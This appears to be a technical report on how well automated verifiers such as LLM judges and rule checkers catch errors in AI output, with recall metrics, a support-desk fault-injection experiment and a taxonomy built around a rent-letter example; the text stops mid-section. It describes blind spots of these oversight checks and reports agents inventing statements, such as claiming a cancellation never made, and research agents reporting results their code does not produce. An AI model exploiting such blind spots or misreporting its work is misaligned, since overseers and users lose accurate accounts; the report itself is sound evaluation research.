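# Which errors automated verifiers catch and which they miss

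## What is an automated verifier, and how is its recall measured?

An automated verifier is a program or an AI model that checks the work of another AI system and accepts it, rejects it or lists its faults. Developers use verifiers to score models on benchmarks, to supply a reward signal in training, and to decide whether an answer, a code change or an agent's action goes ahead without human review. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, querying databases or issuing refunds. A good verifier stops faulty work and lets correct work through. Researchers can measure both, but they usually measure the first by counting how many known faults the verifier flags, which can make it seem better at detecting faults than it is.

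### What the output is compared with

Every verifier holds the output up against something else, and that something limits what it can notice.

Executed tests run a program and compare its behaviour with expected results written in advance. In SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software projects, the model sees the bug description and the code but not the tests, and its fix must pass every test. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that some of the original tests were so specific that they could reject correct fixes, and that others covered only one of several valid readings of a vague task. For agents, the equivalent is often to compare states, such as the final contents of a database with the expected contents. This check can be weak. *Veritas* (2026) audited the official verifiers of several agent benchmarks and counted a finding only after running a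 concrete counterexample against the real verifier. Of the 146 tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents, 33 had a verifier that rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted a near miss. On 24 more, the database comparison passed an agent that did nothing.

A rule checker compares the output with explicit conditions, such as "no refund may exceed the authorised amount". It takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same output, but it misses any error that no rule covers.

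A proof checker such as Lean compares each inference in a formal proof with the rules of logic. If the proof passes, the theorem as stated follows, but it may not be the theorem that somebody wanted. The Stanford VeriBench paper, which pairs 884 Python programs with Lean versions, calls this the gap between "looks formal" and "actually says the right thing".

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to give a verdict or a score. It compares the output with the instructions, any reference answer or source material in the prompt, and what it learned in training. That makes it the most flexible kind of verifier, but also a less consistent one. On MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark with one shared model judge, the *Veritas* audit found that the verdict changed between runs on identical input for 72 of 500 tasks.

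Critic models resemble judges but identify specific faults. In the pipeline from *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), a critic model reads a proof and writes a bug report that sorts problems into critical errors and gaps in justification. The pipeline accepts a proof only after it passes five such readings in a row. Other models, often called process reward models, score each step of a solution separately, so a solution with the right answer can still lose marks for a wrong step.

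### Two rates and a clean twin

The basic measurements are two fractions:

recall = faulty outputs flagged ÷ all faulty outputs

false-alarm rate = correct outputs flagged ÷ all correct outputs

Neither means much alone. A verifier that flags everything has perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of 100%.

Papers differ on whether correct or faulty work counts as the "positive" case. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests programs that models write to check agents' work, treats correct work as positive. Its true positive rate is therefore the share of correct work that passes, and its true negative rate is what most people would call the recall of faults. Its main score is the sum of the two percentages minus 100, which equals recall minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points, as this report uses those terms. A verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and a perfect one scores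 100.

The same difference determines how far anyone can trust a benchmark score that a judge produced. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates this with a judge that wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect ones. If a share θ of a model's answers is truly correct, the judge will on average report 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ). A model that gets half its answers right scores 60%, and a model that gets none right still scores 30%. Solving for θ gives the correction:

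true share correct = (reported share − share of faults missed) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

When recall equals the false-alarm rate the denominator is zero, and the reported score carries no information about the model at all.

Subtracting one rate from the other is fair, though, only if the faulty and correct outputs differ only in the fault. They usually differ in other ways too. Faults may cluster in harder or odder cases, which a verifier might flag anyway. So researchers put one known error into a copy of a correct output and show the verifier both versions separately. The original is called the faulty copy's clean twin. Paired discrimination is how well the verifier tells the two apart, and it comes in two forms.

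Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, who planted errors in the runs of agents working with health records, gives the form for yes-or-no verdicts. Take n pairs. Let b₁₀ be the number in which the verifier flags only the faulty copy, and b₀₁ the number in which it flags only the clean twin. Then

Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) ÷ n

which equals the flag rate on the faulty copies minus the flag rate on their twins. Chance is 0 and perfection is 1. Pairs in which the verifier flags both versions, or neither, contribute nothing.

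The other form suits verifiers that give scores. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, who removed facts from clinical notes, count the share of pairs in which the flawed note scores below its twin, plus half of the ties:

D = (pairs in the right order + ½ × ties) ÷ n

Chance performance gives a D of 0.5. For yes-or-no verdicts, D = ½ + Δ/2, so the two are the same measure on different scales. A D of 0.75 corresponds to a Δ of only 0.5.

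A simpler variant omits the subtraction and uses b₁₀ ÷ n, which is never lower than Δ. *EngTrace* (2025), which examines engineering calculations step by step, counts a planted defect as caught only if the judge flags the altered step and does not flag the original version of that step.

Paired discrimination is a laboratory measurement. As Fox and colleagues stress, a deployed verifier never has an error-free version of the output to compare against. The paired score is therefore an upper bound on its ability, and the measure that matters in deployment is recall on single outputs, considered together with the false-alarm rate.

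### The support-desk experiment

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) demonstrates most clearly why pairing matters. It uses a simulated customer-support desk that handles refund requests. The agent has seven tools and a written procedure: identify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm eligibility, refund exactly the authorised amount or pass the case to a human, then reply. A fixed script carries out the procedure correctly every time. An injector then changes one step and replays the edited run, so each faulty run has a known fault at a known step and a matching run without the fault.

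The simulated environment is deliberately permissive. Like a real payment system, its refund tool pays out even if nobody checked that the order was eligible. Some faults therefore don't change the result. If the agent skips the check on an order that was eligible anyway, the customer gets the right amount and the same message as if the agent had checked.

Mohammadi made 50 faults of each of six types and added 100 clean runs. One judge, the open model Qwen2.5 14B, received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. In another configuration, the same model received every step and an instruction to check each one against the procedure.

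| Planted fault | Does the reply change? | Reply-only judge: recall | Reply-only judge: Δ | Step-checking judge: recall | Step-checking judge: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | No | 74% | 0.00 | 100% | +1.00 |
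| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% | 0.00 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Stops before acting | Yes | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |
| Clean runs (false alarms) | – | 33% | – | 0% | – |

In the first four rows, a judge that reads only the reply catches no improper refunds, though a developer who saw the recall column alone might conclude that it catches three quarters of them.

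The zero follows from what the verifier receives as input, so a better model would not change it. A verifier's view is all the input it receives. If a fault leaves the view unchanged, the verifier receives the same input for the faulty run and for the clean twin. Its verdict depends only on that input, and perhaps on randomness in sampling, so it is equally likely to flag either run and the expected difference is zero. In the experiment, the judge's verdicts, stated confidence and written reasons were identical in all 151 such pairs for which the clean twin was also judged. The argument would not apply to a judge that could look things up, say by querying the refund system, because its view would include more than the reply.

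The 34% to 76% recall came from how often the judge flagged ordinary replies. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, 10 of 17 clean refunds with a restocking fee, 10 of 16 clean cases in which the order was already refunded, and none of the other 50 clean runs. Faults that only make sense where a refund is due were placed in the scenarios this judge already flagged often, so their flag rate was high, while faults that the injector could place in any scenario had a low one. When Mohammadi reran the same prompt in October 2026 on a newer version of the software that serves the model, recall on those four types fell to between 20% and 26%. The judge's input had not changed, and Δ was zero both times.

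Subtracting the overall false-alarm rate from recall would not have fixed this. Across all six types, the reply-only judge had a recall of 0.61 and a false-alarm rate of 0.33, a difference of 0.28, but its paired discrimination was 0.16. Much of its apparent skill came from which scenarios happened to contain the faults.

Sorting the faults by their consequences doesn't fix the problem either. The judge flagged 84% of the faults that spoiled the outcome (a refund of the wrong amount, or neither a refund nor an escalation) and 45% of those that left it correct, which suggests that it is better at catching serious faults. But measured against the clean twins, those figures shrink to +0.39 and +0.05, and the two fault types that alter the reply account for all of what remains.

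The step-checking judge did far better on faults in the procedure, but that record doesn't show general competence. It missed most of the invented statements, the last fault type in the table. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription, but the records showed no such cancellation. The judge found all six steps in order and passed the run with 92% confidence. Of the four invented sentences in the test, it flagged one (about an apology voucher) every time and the other three only once in 42 attempts, although it had all the evidence it needed.

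### What the view settles, and what it leaves open

The two judges differed in both their instructions and what they saw, so Mohammadi tested each combination of the two. When the judge saw only the reply, telling it to check each step made no difference on faults that leave the reply unchanged, as the argument above implies. When it saw every step but was told to judge the reply, Δ on those faults was +0.69, and this rose to +1.00 when it was told to check each step. The gap came entirely from the less obvious procedural faults. Even when told to judge the reply, the model flagged all 100 improper refunds, but it flagged only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order twice and never read the policy.

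These effect sizes come from one smallish model from 2024 in one toy environment. The same pattern appeared when Ghafouri's six judges read only a clinical agent's final answer: they also scored about zero on errors that left the answer unchanged.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, found a case in which extra material made stronger judges much worse. The judges had to detect when an answer cited an internet standard that a later one had replaced. Every judge received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, and some also received a line from an official-looking record of replacements. With a correct record, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 caught all 48 faults. The researchers then deleted half of the entries, so the record wrongly listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. From the texts alone, Gemini and GPT-5.5 had each caught 23 of those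 24 faults. With the incomplete record added, Gemini caught 1 and GPT-5.5 caught 9.

Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help the judges catch the errors they had started missing. Warning them that the record was incomplete restored nearly all of the lost catches for both models, but also brought back the false alarms. On 48 correct answers citing a standard that a newer one had updated but not replaced, GPT-5.5 went from no false alarms to 8 and Gemini from none to 6, the same numbers as without any record. The judges seem to have switched between relying on the record and ignoring it, rather than weighing it against the texts.

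A verifier can therefore detect a fault only if the fault changes the information available to the verifier, but such a change is far from sufficient for detection. We can work out whether a fault would cause that change before running anything.

### When faults are rare

Test sets for verifiers tend to contain many faults, because they are built to measure how well verifiers catch them. In Mohammadi's set, 300 of the 400 runs are faulty. Faults are probably much rarer in real traffic, so a flag there is more likely to be a false alarm.

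The relevant quantity is precision, the share of flags that point to a real fault. If a share π of all outputs is faulty, then

precision = π × recall ÷ (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

If 5% of runs are faulty, then 50 of every 1,000 are faulty, and the reply-only judge flags about 31 of them (recall 0.61). It also flags about 314 of the 950 correct runs (false-alarm rate 0.33). Only 31 of these roughly 345 flags are real, a precision of 0.09, so anyone checking them would waste time on about ten of every eleven. On the test set, the same judge raises 184 true flags and 33 false ones, a precision of 0.85. Its precision is higher there only because a larger share of the test runs are faulty.

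This overstates how well the judge detects faults, because it counts every flag on a faulty run as a success, including flags the judge would have raised without the fault.

At a fault rate of 5%, correct outputs outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1, so most flags mark real faults only if the false-alarm rate is below one nineteenth of the recall. For a verifier that catches 86% of faults, as the step-checking judge did overall, that limit is about 4.5%. Showing that a verifier meets such a limit takes many clean outputs. The step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6% (at 95% confidence). Its precision at a 5% fault rate could therefore be between 0.55 and 1.00.

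Fault-heavy test sets also flatter verifiers that flag indiscriminately, and the popular F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number, makes this worse. An 8-billion-parameter judge in the support-desk experiment flagged 397 of 400 runs, including every clean one. Its paired discrimination was about zero and its F1 was 0.85. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) shows the same distortion reversing a ranking. A judge built on a Qwen model caught 87% of faulty models with a false-alarm rate of 53%, while a battery of automatic tests caught 48% with no false alarms. F1 puts the judge ahead, 0.82 to 0.65. Recall minus false alarms puts the tests ahead, 0.48 to 0.34. (A stronger judge, DeepSeek-V4-flash, beat both on the second measure with 0.72, so this is no general verdict in favour of tests.)

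### The right flag for the wrong reason

All of these measures credit a verifier for saying that something is wrong. Anyone who has to repair the fault needs to know what.

*Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* introduces Task Verification Bench, which uses real defects in coding benchmarks that the benchmarks' authors later acknowledged and fixed. An AI agent gets the original, defective task and has to find what is wrong with it. Counting any "defective" verdict on these tasks as a success overstates detection by up to 54 percentage points, compared with requiring the agent to identify the actual defect. By the stricter standard, a system built on GPT-5.4 reached a recall of 35% to 60%.

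Security checking shows how such a gap can arise. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) gave four recent models 64 pairs of functions. Each pair had one function with a use-after-free error, in which the program goes on using memory it has already released, and a patched version of the same function. The models' verdicts were right 46% to 60% of the time, but they named the correct type of flaw in only 3% to 16% of the faulty functions. Each model also called both versions vulnerable in at least a third of the pairs, so many of the correct verdicts on faulty code came from a tendency to call such code faulty. Because half of the functions were faulty, accuracy converts directly into paired discrimination (Δ). The best model's 60% is a Δ of 0.20, and the worst model's 46% is slightly below chance.

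*Beyond Blind Compliance* (2026) found a similar gap in a quite different task, where models had to notice that a question about the text in an image could not be answered as posed. When prompted to check for this, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 61.5% of the invalid tasks but gave the right diagnosis for 7.25%. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet showed much smaller gaps on the same tasks, so the size of the gap depends partly on the model.

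The effect of scoring judges by their stated reason also depends on how open the question is. Shah and colleagues scored their judges this way and found that it hardly mattered when the judges worked from the texts: GPT-5.5 flagged 46 of 48 faults, all 46 for the right reason. The judge was looking for one well-defined error and chose its reason from a short list. A mismatch between the judge's label and the official one also doesn't always mean that the judge misunderstood the fault. Mohammadi's step-checking judge gave the wrong type for 74 of the 257 faults it detected, but many of these were requests for the policy of an invented product, which it defensibly classed as use of the wrong tool.

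### Planted errors and natural ones

Nearly everything above relies on planted errors, because their locations are known and each comes with an otherwise identical version that lacks the error. Errors that a model makes unprompted have to be found and labelled first, and they have no such version for comparison. It is still unclear whether a verifier that catches planted errors will also catch unprompted ones.

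Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, tested one verifier on both planted errors and a model's own errors. The verifier scores an AI's answers to questions about a database and decides whether to show each answer to users or withhold it. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each. The verifier withheld every answer with a nonexistent table, a bad join between tables, a placeholder code treated as a value, or a wrong number in the text. For subtler errors, such as a wrong time window or a partial answer, it withheld 70% to 90%. It withheld 43.7% of the wrong answers that GPT-5.1 had actually produced, and 35.7% of the correct ones.

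Part of the contrast is an artefact, since the system was already withholding a third or more of the answers before anyone planted an error in them. But most of it seems real, and the explanation is not mysterious. The planted errors were those that the checks had been designed to catch. A model's own wrong answer more often comes from choosing the wrong column or the wrong definition and then calculating correctly, and such an answer has nothing visibly broken in it. (A language model, GPT-5.4, supplied the labels of right and wrong here, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

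The support-desk experiment had a similar result on a much smaller sample. When a language model drove the agent in place of the script, the rule checker found 13 faulty runs out of 60, all because the agent stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same series of runs. The injector ended every planted case with one stock sentence saying that the agent was looking into the matter. It therefore produced no cases like the seven unplanted ones the judge missed, in which the agent looked up the order and then wrote something that read like a resolution.

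Agents checking their own work give another estimate for natural errors. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) followed ten agents on command-line tasks and found that they almost always tested a finished solution before submitting it. When a check signalled an error, it was right 93% of the time on average. But the checks detected only 61% of the wrong solutions, ranging from 49% to 72% across models.

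Planted errors can also make a verifier look worse than it is. Edits meant to introduce an error sometimes fail to do so. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) tests AI reviewers on research papers with planted mistakes. In a manual audit of 40 of these mistakes, 33 were judged valid, 2 were judged not to be errors and 5 were ambiguous. The original documents, though assumed to be clean, may also contain errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) notes that its 150 planted errors are not an exhaustive list of the defects in its documents, so a critic can lose marks for reporting a genuine defect that isn't on the list.

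Making planted errors more realistic may not be a sufficient remedy. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the synthetic arithmetic errors covered 95% to 99% of the mistakes the models made naturally, but training on them did not teach the models to correct themselves. This result is about training, not testing verifiers, but it suggests that an error can match natural ones in content and still differ in some way that matters to a model.

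A more promising method is to collect errors that somebody later fixed. The patched functions that Hu and colleagues used and the corrected benchmark tasks in Task Verification Bench provide naturally occurring errors, each paired with something close to an error-free copy. However, human programmers and benchmark authors made most of these errors, and a verifier of AI output has to catch the mistakes that models make.

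## What kinds of error can an AI's output contain?

A verifier can detect only faults that change its input, so the seven classes below sort errors by what a checker would need to tell the faulty output from a correct one. Sometimes the output is enough, but sometimes the checker also needs a document, a calculation, or knowledge of what somebody wanted.

### One letter, seven faults

A landlord asks an AI assistant to draft a letter announcing a 4% rent rise on a flat in England. The current rent is £1,000 a month, so the new rent should be £1,040. Landlords in England must propose a rise on an official notice, *Form 4A* (2026), and the letter will go out with it.

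| Class | Fault in the letter | What a verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Surface inconsistency | Announces a 4% rise from £1,000 to £1,050 | The output alone |
| Contradiction of the evidence | Names the wrong tenant | The source, here the tenancy agreement |
| Reasoning error | Miscounts the notice period | The ability to redo the work |
| Omission | Leaves out the right to object | A list of what should be there |
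| Specification misreading | Applies the rise to the whole building | The intended meaning |
| Wrong goal | Drives away a tenant the landlord wanted to keep | The person's purpose |
| Value error | Belittles the tenant's hardship | A standard of what matters |

A verifier can tell that the three figures in the first row are inconsistent by multiplying 1,000 by 1.04. To detect a wrong name, it needs the tenancy agreement, because a wrong name looks as plausible as the correct one.

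The notice period is harder to check. *Form 4A* requires at least two months' notice, and the new rent must start at the beginning of a tenancy period. Suppose the landlord delivers the letter on 25 March and the periods start on the 20th of each month. The assistant counts two rent days, 20 April and 20 May, and gives 20 May as the start date. But two months from 25 March is 25 May, so the new rent can't start until the next period begins on 20 June. The letter is internally consistent and no document contains the correct date, so the verifier has to calculate it.

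The form also tells tenants that they can refer the new rent to a tribunal, and that they don't have to pay the new amount until the tribunal decides. If the letter leaves this out, every sentence in it can still be true, so a verifier that only compares each sentence with the records will miss the omission. To catch it, the verifier also needs a source that specifies what the letter must contain, such as a law, a template or the form itself.

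The other three faults depend more on people than on documents. Suppose the landlord typed "put the rent at Mill House up by 4%", meaning one flat, but the assistant announces a rise for the whole building. The assistant has correctly carried out a reasonable reading of the instruction, but not the one the landlord intended.

In the wrong-goal version, the assistant understands the instruction as the landlord intended. But the landlord also wanted to keep the tenant, who always pays on time, and the tenant moves out because the letter includes a stern paragraph about eviction for arrears.

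The letter would contain a value error if the tenant had written that her employer had cut her hours and it replied that £40 a month is no hardship for anyone who budgets sensibly. No record contradicts this, and the landlord may even like it. To object, a verifier needs a standard that gives weight to her hardship. English law supplies part of one, since tribunals can defer an increase by up to two months in cases of hardship, according to Property118's *Rent increase rules for landlords under the Renters’ Rights Act* (2025). But a verifier can't use that rule to judge whether a sentence is contemptuous.

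### Meaning, purpose and values

We could separate these last three classes by showing the landlord the finished letter. If the error was a specification misreading, the landlord would say the letter isn't what they asked for. If it was a wrong goal, they would admit the letter is what they asked for, but say it isn't what they wanted. The landlord may approve a letter that contains a value error, so this test can miss that class.

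In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) similarly distinguishes, among others, an AI that follows instructions, one that follows the intention behind them, one that does what the person would want if rational and informed, and one that does what is morally right. In a specification misreading, the AI follows the instruction but not the intention. With a wrong goal, it follows the intention but not what the person would want if informed. The landlord did intend to send that letter, but wouldn't have sent it knowing that the tenant would leave.

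Gabriel's example of excessive literalism is King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for. By the landlord test, Midas's case looks more like a wrong goal, because he would have agreed that he had asked for this.

An AI can interpret a request too narrowly or too broadly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of how its models should behave, says requests should be interpreted "neither too literally nor too liberally". Giving only one word to someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may be too literal, while adding content to an essay when asked to improve its flow is probably too liberal. The document treats a person's final goals separately. A user who asks for one bug fix presumably wants the whole program to work, so the model should mention other bugs it notices. The document also says the model should respect decisions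 that are the user's to make, which limits what a check for wrong goals should do. Such a check could warn the landlord that the tenant may leave, but the landlord still decides whether to send the letter.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the rules it publishes for its models' behaviour, classes both misreadings and wrong goals as "misaligned goals". Its example is an assistant that deletes every file when a user asks it to clean up the desktop. Execution errors, where the assistant understands the task but carries it out badly, are a separate category. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* calls this taxonomy reasonable but suggests splitting misaligned goals. The split matters for verification because misreadings and wrong goals call for different questions. Asking what "clean up" means would have saved the files. The landlord's instruction was clear enough, so only asking why they wanted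 the letter, or what else they cared about, would have helped.

Value errors pose a further difficulty because someone has to choose a standard before a verifier can be right or wrong about them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice. Gabriel points out that an AI can follow only somebody's beliefs about value, but this leaves open whose beliefs it should follow.

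### Faults that fit two classes

The same mistake can belong to different classes depending on how it appears in the output. If the letter gives only the new rent of £1,050, without the percentage or the old rent, it contains no inconsistency, and the verifier needs the landlord's instruction and the current rent to find the mistake.

Many of the unclear cases can be settled by choosing the first class in the table whose requirement is enough to expose the fault. Suppose the landlord asks only for a letter, and the assistant drafts a flawless one but never mentions the official form. *Landlord guidance on rent increases for assured periodic tenancies*, from the English local authority BCP Council, warns that a notice may not be valid if the landlord doesn't follow the correct process. The fault could be classed as a wrong goal, because the landlord's purpose was to raise the rent and the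 letter alone won't do that. But a verifier with the council's checklist could catch the fault without knowing the landlord's purpose, so the rule makes it an omission.

Other papers break ties differently. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) assigns a failure to the stage where the defect entered, if the evidence shows this, and otherwise to the stage where it first became visible. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) lets reviewers record one primary cause and several contributing ones. Those rules suit people who have to repair the system. The rule used here is for choosing a verifier, and it doesn't indicate who should fix the fault or how much harm the fault does.

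### What other ways of sorting hide

Benchmarks often group failures by the topic of the question, which shows the subjects a model does badly on but not the kinds of error it makes. A model can fail a question about differential equations because it misread the question, made an arithmetic mistake or left out half of the answer, and each error needs a different check.

In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) set out to sort failures by what went wrong. ErrorMap is their method, and ErrorAtlas is the list of categories it produced. They sampled about a tenth of the failures from 83 models on 35 datasets, roughly 7,000 answers. For each one, a language model received the question, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. It listed what a correct answer required, checked the failed answer against each requirement, and labelled the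 first major error. They then used further prompts to merge the labels into 17 categories.

In ErrorAtlas, missing required elements made up 15.6% of the errors, misinterpreted specifications 11.5% and logical reasoning errors 9.1%. The paper's main list of categories puts logical errors first, although it is supposedly in order of frequency. ErrorAtlas separates logical, computation, counting and unit-conversion errors, but the seven-class scheme counts all four as reasoning errors because a verifier exposes them by redoing the work. Together they account for 24% of the errors.

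That difference affects the paper's finding that about 44% of the errors on three benchmarks of difficult reasoning or knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH) had little to do with reasoning. The 44% includes computation errors, which make up 22% of all errors on those benchmarks. For somebody choosing a verifier, at least half of the 44% should therefore count as reasoning errors.

The categories can also hide how easy an error is to catch. In one of the paper's examples, a model had to solve a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001 in positive integers. It found all three solutions, the orderings of 10, 10 and 1, but gave only one as its final answer. The paper presents this as an incomplete response, but it is a surface inconsistency by the rule above, because the final answer doesn't match the working and a verifier could catch that without knowing the solution.

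ErrorMap labels only the first major error, so it would count a rent letter with all seven faults as having one error. This is reasonable for a mathematical solution, where one wrong step spoils the rest, but less so for a letter, where the wrong name and the missing right to object are unrelated.

Engineers repairing a system tend to sort errors by cause. Li and colleagues did this for 1,196 failures of AI agents reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs, and for 397 from the research literature. They point out that a failed tool call can have several causes. The agent may have invented an argument, the outside service may have been down, or the service may have sent back a malformed response that the agent didn't check. Each needs a different repair, but if all three produce the same error message, a simple check for that message catches them all. A single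 cause, such as an arithmetic slip, can also produce errors that differ in how easy they are to catch. It might produce a wrong figure of £1,050 that anybody can spot, or one that can't be spotted without knowing the old rent.

Their data also show that the mix of error types depends on where researchers look. Failures of external tools made up 26.3% of the GitHub cases but 2.8% of those from the literature, while planning failures made up 0.7% and 8.1%. The ErrorAtlas percentages come from benchmarks, so they probably don't carry over to everyday use.

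The published scheme closest to the seven classes comes from research on hallucination, meaning plausible but false or unsupported output. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations by whether the output conflicts with the instruction, the supplied text, itself or known facts. Its 11 types include omission, but none covers wrong goals or values.

Errors about the outside world don't have their own class in the rent-letter table. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the view that factual errors should be kept separate from hallucinations, because judging factual accuracy requires an outside reference, while judging hallucination requires only the evidence the model was supposed to use. Not everyone separates them this way, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes several overlapping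 schemes with no agreed framework. Here both count as contradictions of the evidence, since a verifier needs a source in either case. But it makes a practical difference whether the verifier is given the source or has to find or recall it.

In *HAD*, for example, Xu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to detect and classify the errors. It chose the right label for 83% of their test outputs, but its F1 scores were only 0.36 and 0.27 on the two types that involve wrong facts about the world. It often labelled these outputs as free of hallucination, which Xu and colleagues attribute mainly to a lack of background knowledge.

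*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that many failures of AI research agents are not visible in the agent's final report, for example when the agent claims a result that its own code doesn't produce. A judge that received only the transcript found 63.5% of the failures that human experts had marked, while a judge that could also inspect the code, logs and data found 80.7%. The second judge also had a more detailed procedure and could run code, so the extra material may not explain the whole gain.

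### Do annotators agree on the class?

A scheme like this is of limited use if two people put the same error in different classes. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Agreement on error types often starts low and rises as people sharpen the definitions. Li and colleagues measured a kappa of about 0.3 to 0.4 in a pilot. After they rewrote their rules for borderline cases, two human annotators reached 0.61 to 0.79, depending on what they were labelling. Fei and colleagues needed five rounds to reach 0.85 on their 45 failure patterns. Their three experts revised the definitions until they agreed, so annotators new to the definitions would probably agree less.

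Yes-or-no questions seem to help annotators agree on which kind of error occurred. *AgentRx* (2026) includes a question about whether the agent's plan was correct, which distinguishes agents that formed a wrong plan from agents that strayed from a correct one. Three annotators using a checklist of such questions reached a mean kappa of 0.89, although on only 30 runs.

More typical agreement scores are lower. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), two raters sorted 480 answers about Vietnamese law into nine categories, and their agreement score was 0.72 before they discussed their disagreements. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the score for agent failures was 0.66 overall but below 0.5 for six of the 18 categories.

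Many of the remaining disputes are over which of two similar categories an error belongs to. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), human experts and two language models all chose the same category for 68.2% of a sample of errors. The disputed errors included cases where a model misapplied what it knew, which some annotators could call a conceptual error and others a reasoning error. ErrorAtlas has similar cases. In one, a model was asked what the Parkinson's drug Tasmar contains. It named the active ingredient and described the drug's uses but left out the inactive ingredients. The paper classifies this as an omission, but one could also say that the model misread the question as a general one about the drug.

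Language models also have trouble labeling errors consistently. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded ErrorMap's prompt, compared 100 of the new diagnoses with the originals by hand, and found that a quarter identified a different error. They acknowledge that error categories aren't sharply defined and that one mistake can reflect several problems.

No study has measured how well annotators agree on these seven classes, but agreement would probably be weakest for the last three. Fei and colleagues found that annotators agree more easily about failures that leave concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts the report, than about failures that require judging how well the agent reflected on its work. Annotators also can't tell a misreading from a wrong goal unless someone tells them what the person meant and wanted.

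People may also disagree about whether a text contains an error, or where the error is. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), human annotators marked the spans of translated text they thought contained errors. Their markings overlapped with an F1 of at most 0.51, and they agreed less on minor errors than on major ones. When annotators disagree, a verifier's measured recall depends partly on whose markings are used as the answer key.

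### Does "deep" just mean "missed"?

If we call the later classes of error "deep" and the earlier ones "shallow", we need to define "deep" without referring to what verifiers miss. Otherwise, the claim that verifiers miss deep errors is true by definition.

Benchmarks can introduce this circularity by accident. *FLAWS* (2025) tests whether models can find errors planted in scientific papers. To keep the test difficult, it discards any planted error that a model finds with an easy prompt. This step left only 4% to 28% of the errors in each category and eliminated nearly all of those in the implementation category. The filter is a sensible way to make a hard test, but if models then do poorly, part of the reason is that the remaining errors were selected because a model had already missed them.

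The seven classes avoid this because anyone can work out what would expose a fault before a verifier sees it. Claims about the classes can therefore turn out to be false. Mohammadi's support-desk experiment contradicts one obvious guess, that verifiers reliably catch the errors early in the table. The invented statements in that experiment are contradictions of the evidence, yet the step-checking judge missed most of them, even though it could see the records.

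Whether an error is missed depends on the verifier. In Ghafouri's clinical tests, the benchmark's grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had deliberately skipped a laboratory check. Yet every planted fault in the study triggered at least one of the three kinds of verifier: the grader, a rule checker or the LLM judges.

ErrorAtlas has no category for wrong goals or value errors, but this is weak evidence that models rarely make them. Its sample contains only answers that a benchmark had already marked as wrong, so it leaves out answers that score well but defeat somebody's purpose. A language model then names the errors, which the paper calls "somewhat circular". Ashury-Tahan and colleagues had another model check the diagnoses, and it accepted about 91%. This does little to remove the circularity, because the second model worked from the same questions and reference answers, which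 contain little or nothing about why anyone wanted the answer.

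## Which errors do verifiers catch reliably?

In 2024, the best models missed most of the errors in a task that came down to comparing two short texts. Surface inconsistencies and contradictions of the evidence should be the easiest errors to catch, since a verifier needs only the output, or the output and a source, to find them. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReaLMistake, a set of 900 answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 in which experts had marked the errors. In one of its three tasks, the answering model had to check each part of a claim against a supplied passage. Human experts caught 95.5% of GPT-4's faulty answers in a sample from this task. Claude 3 Opus caught 39%, and two versions of GPT-4 caught 7% and 12%.

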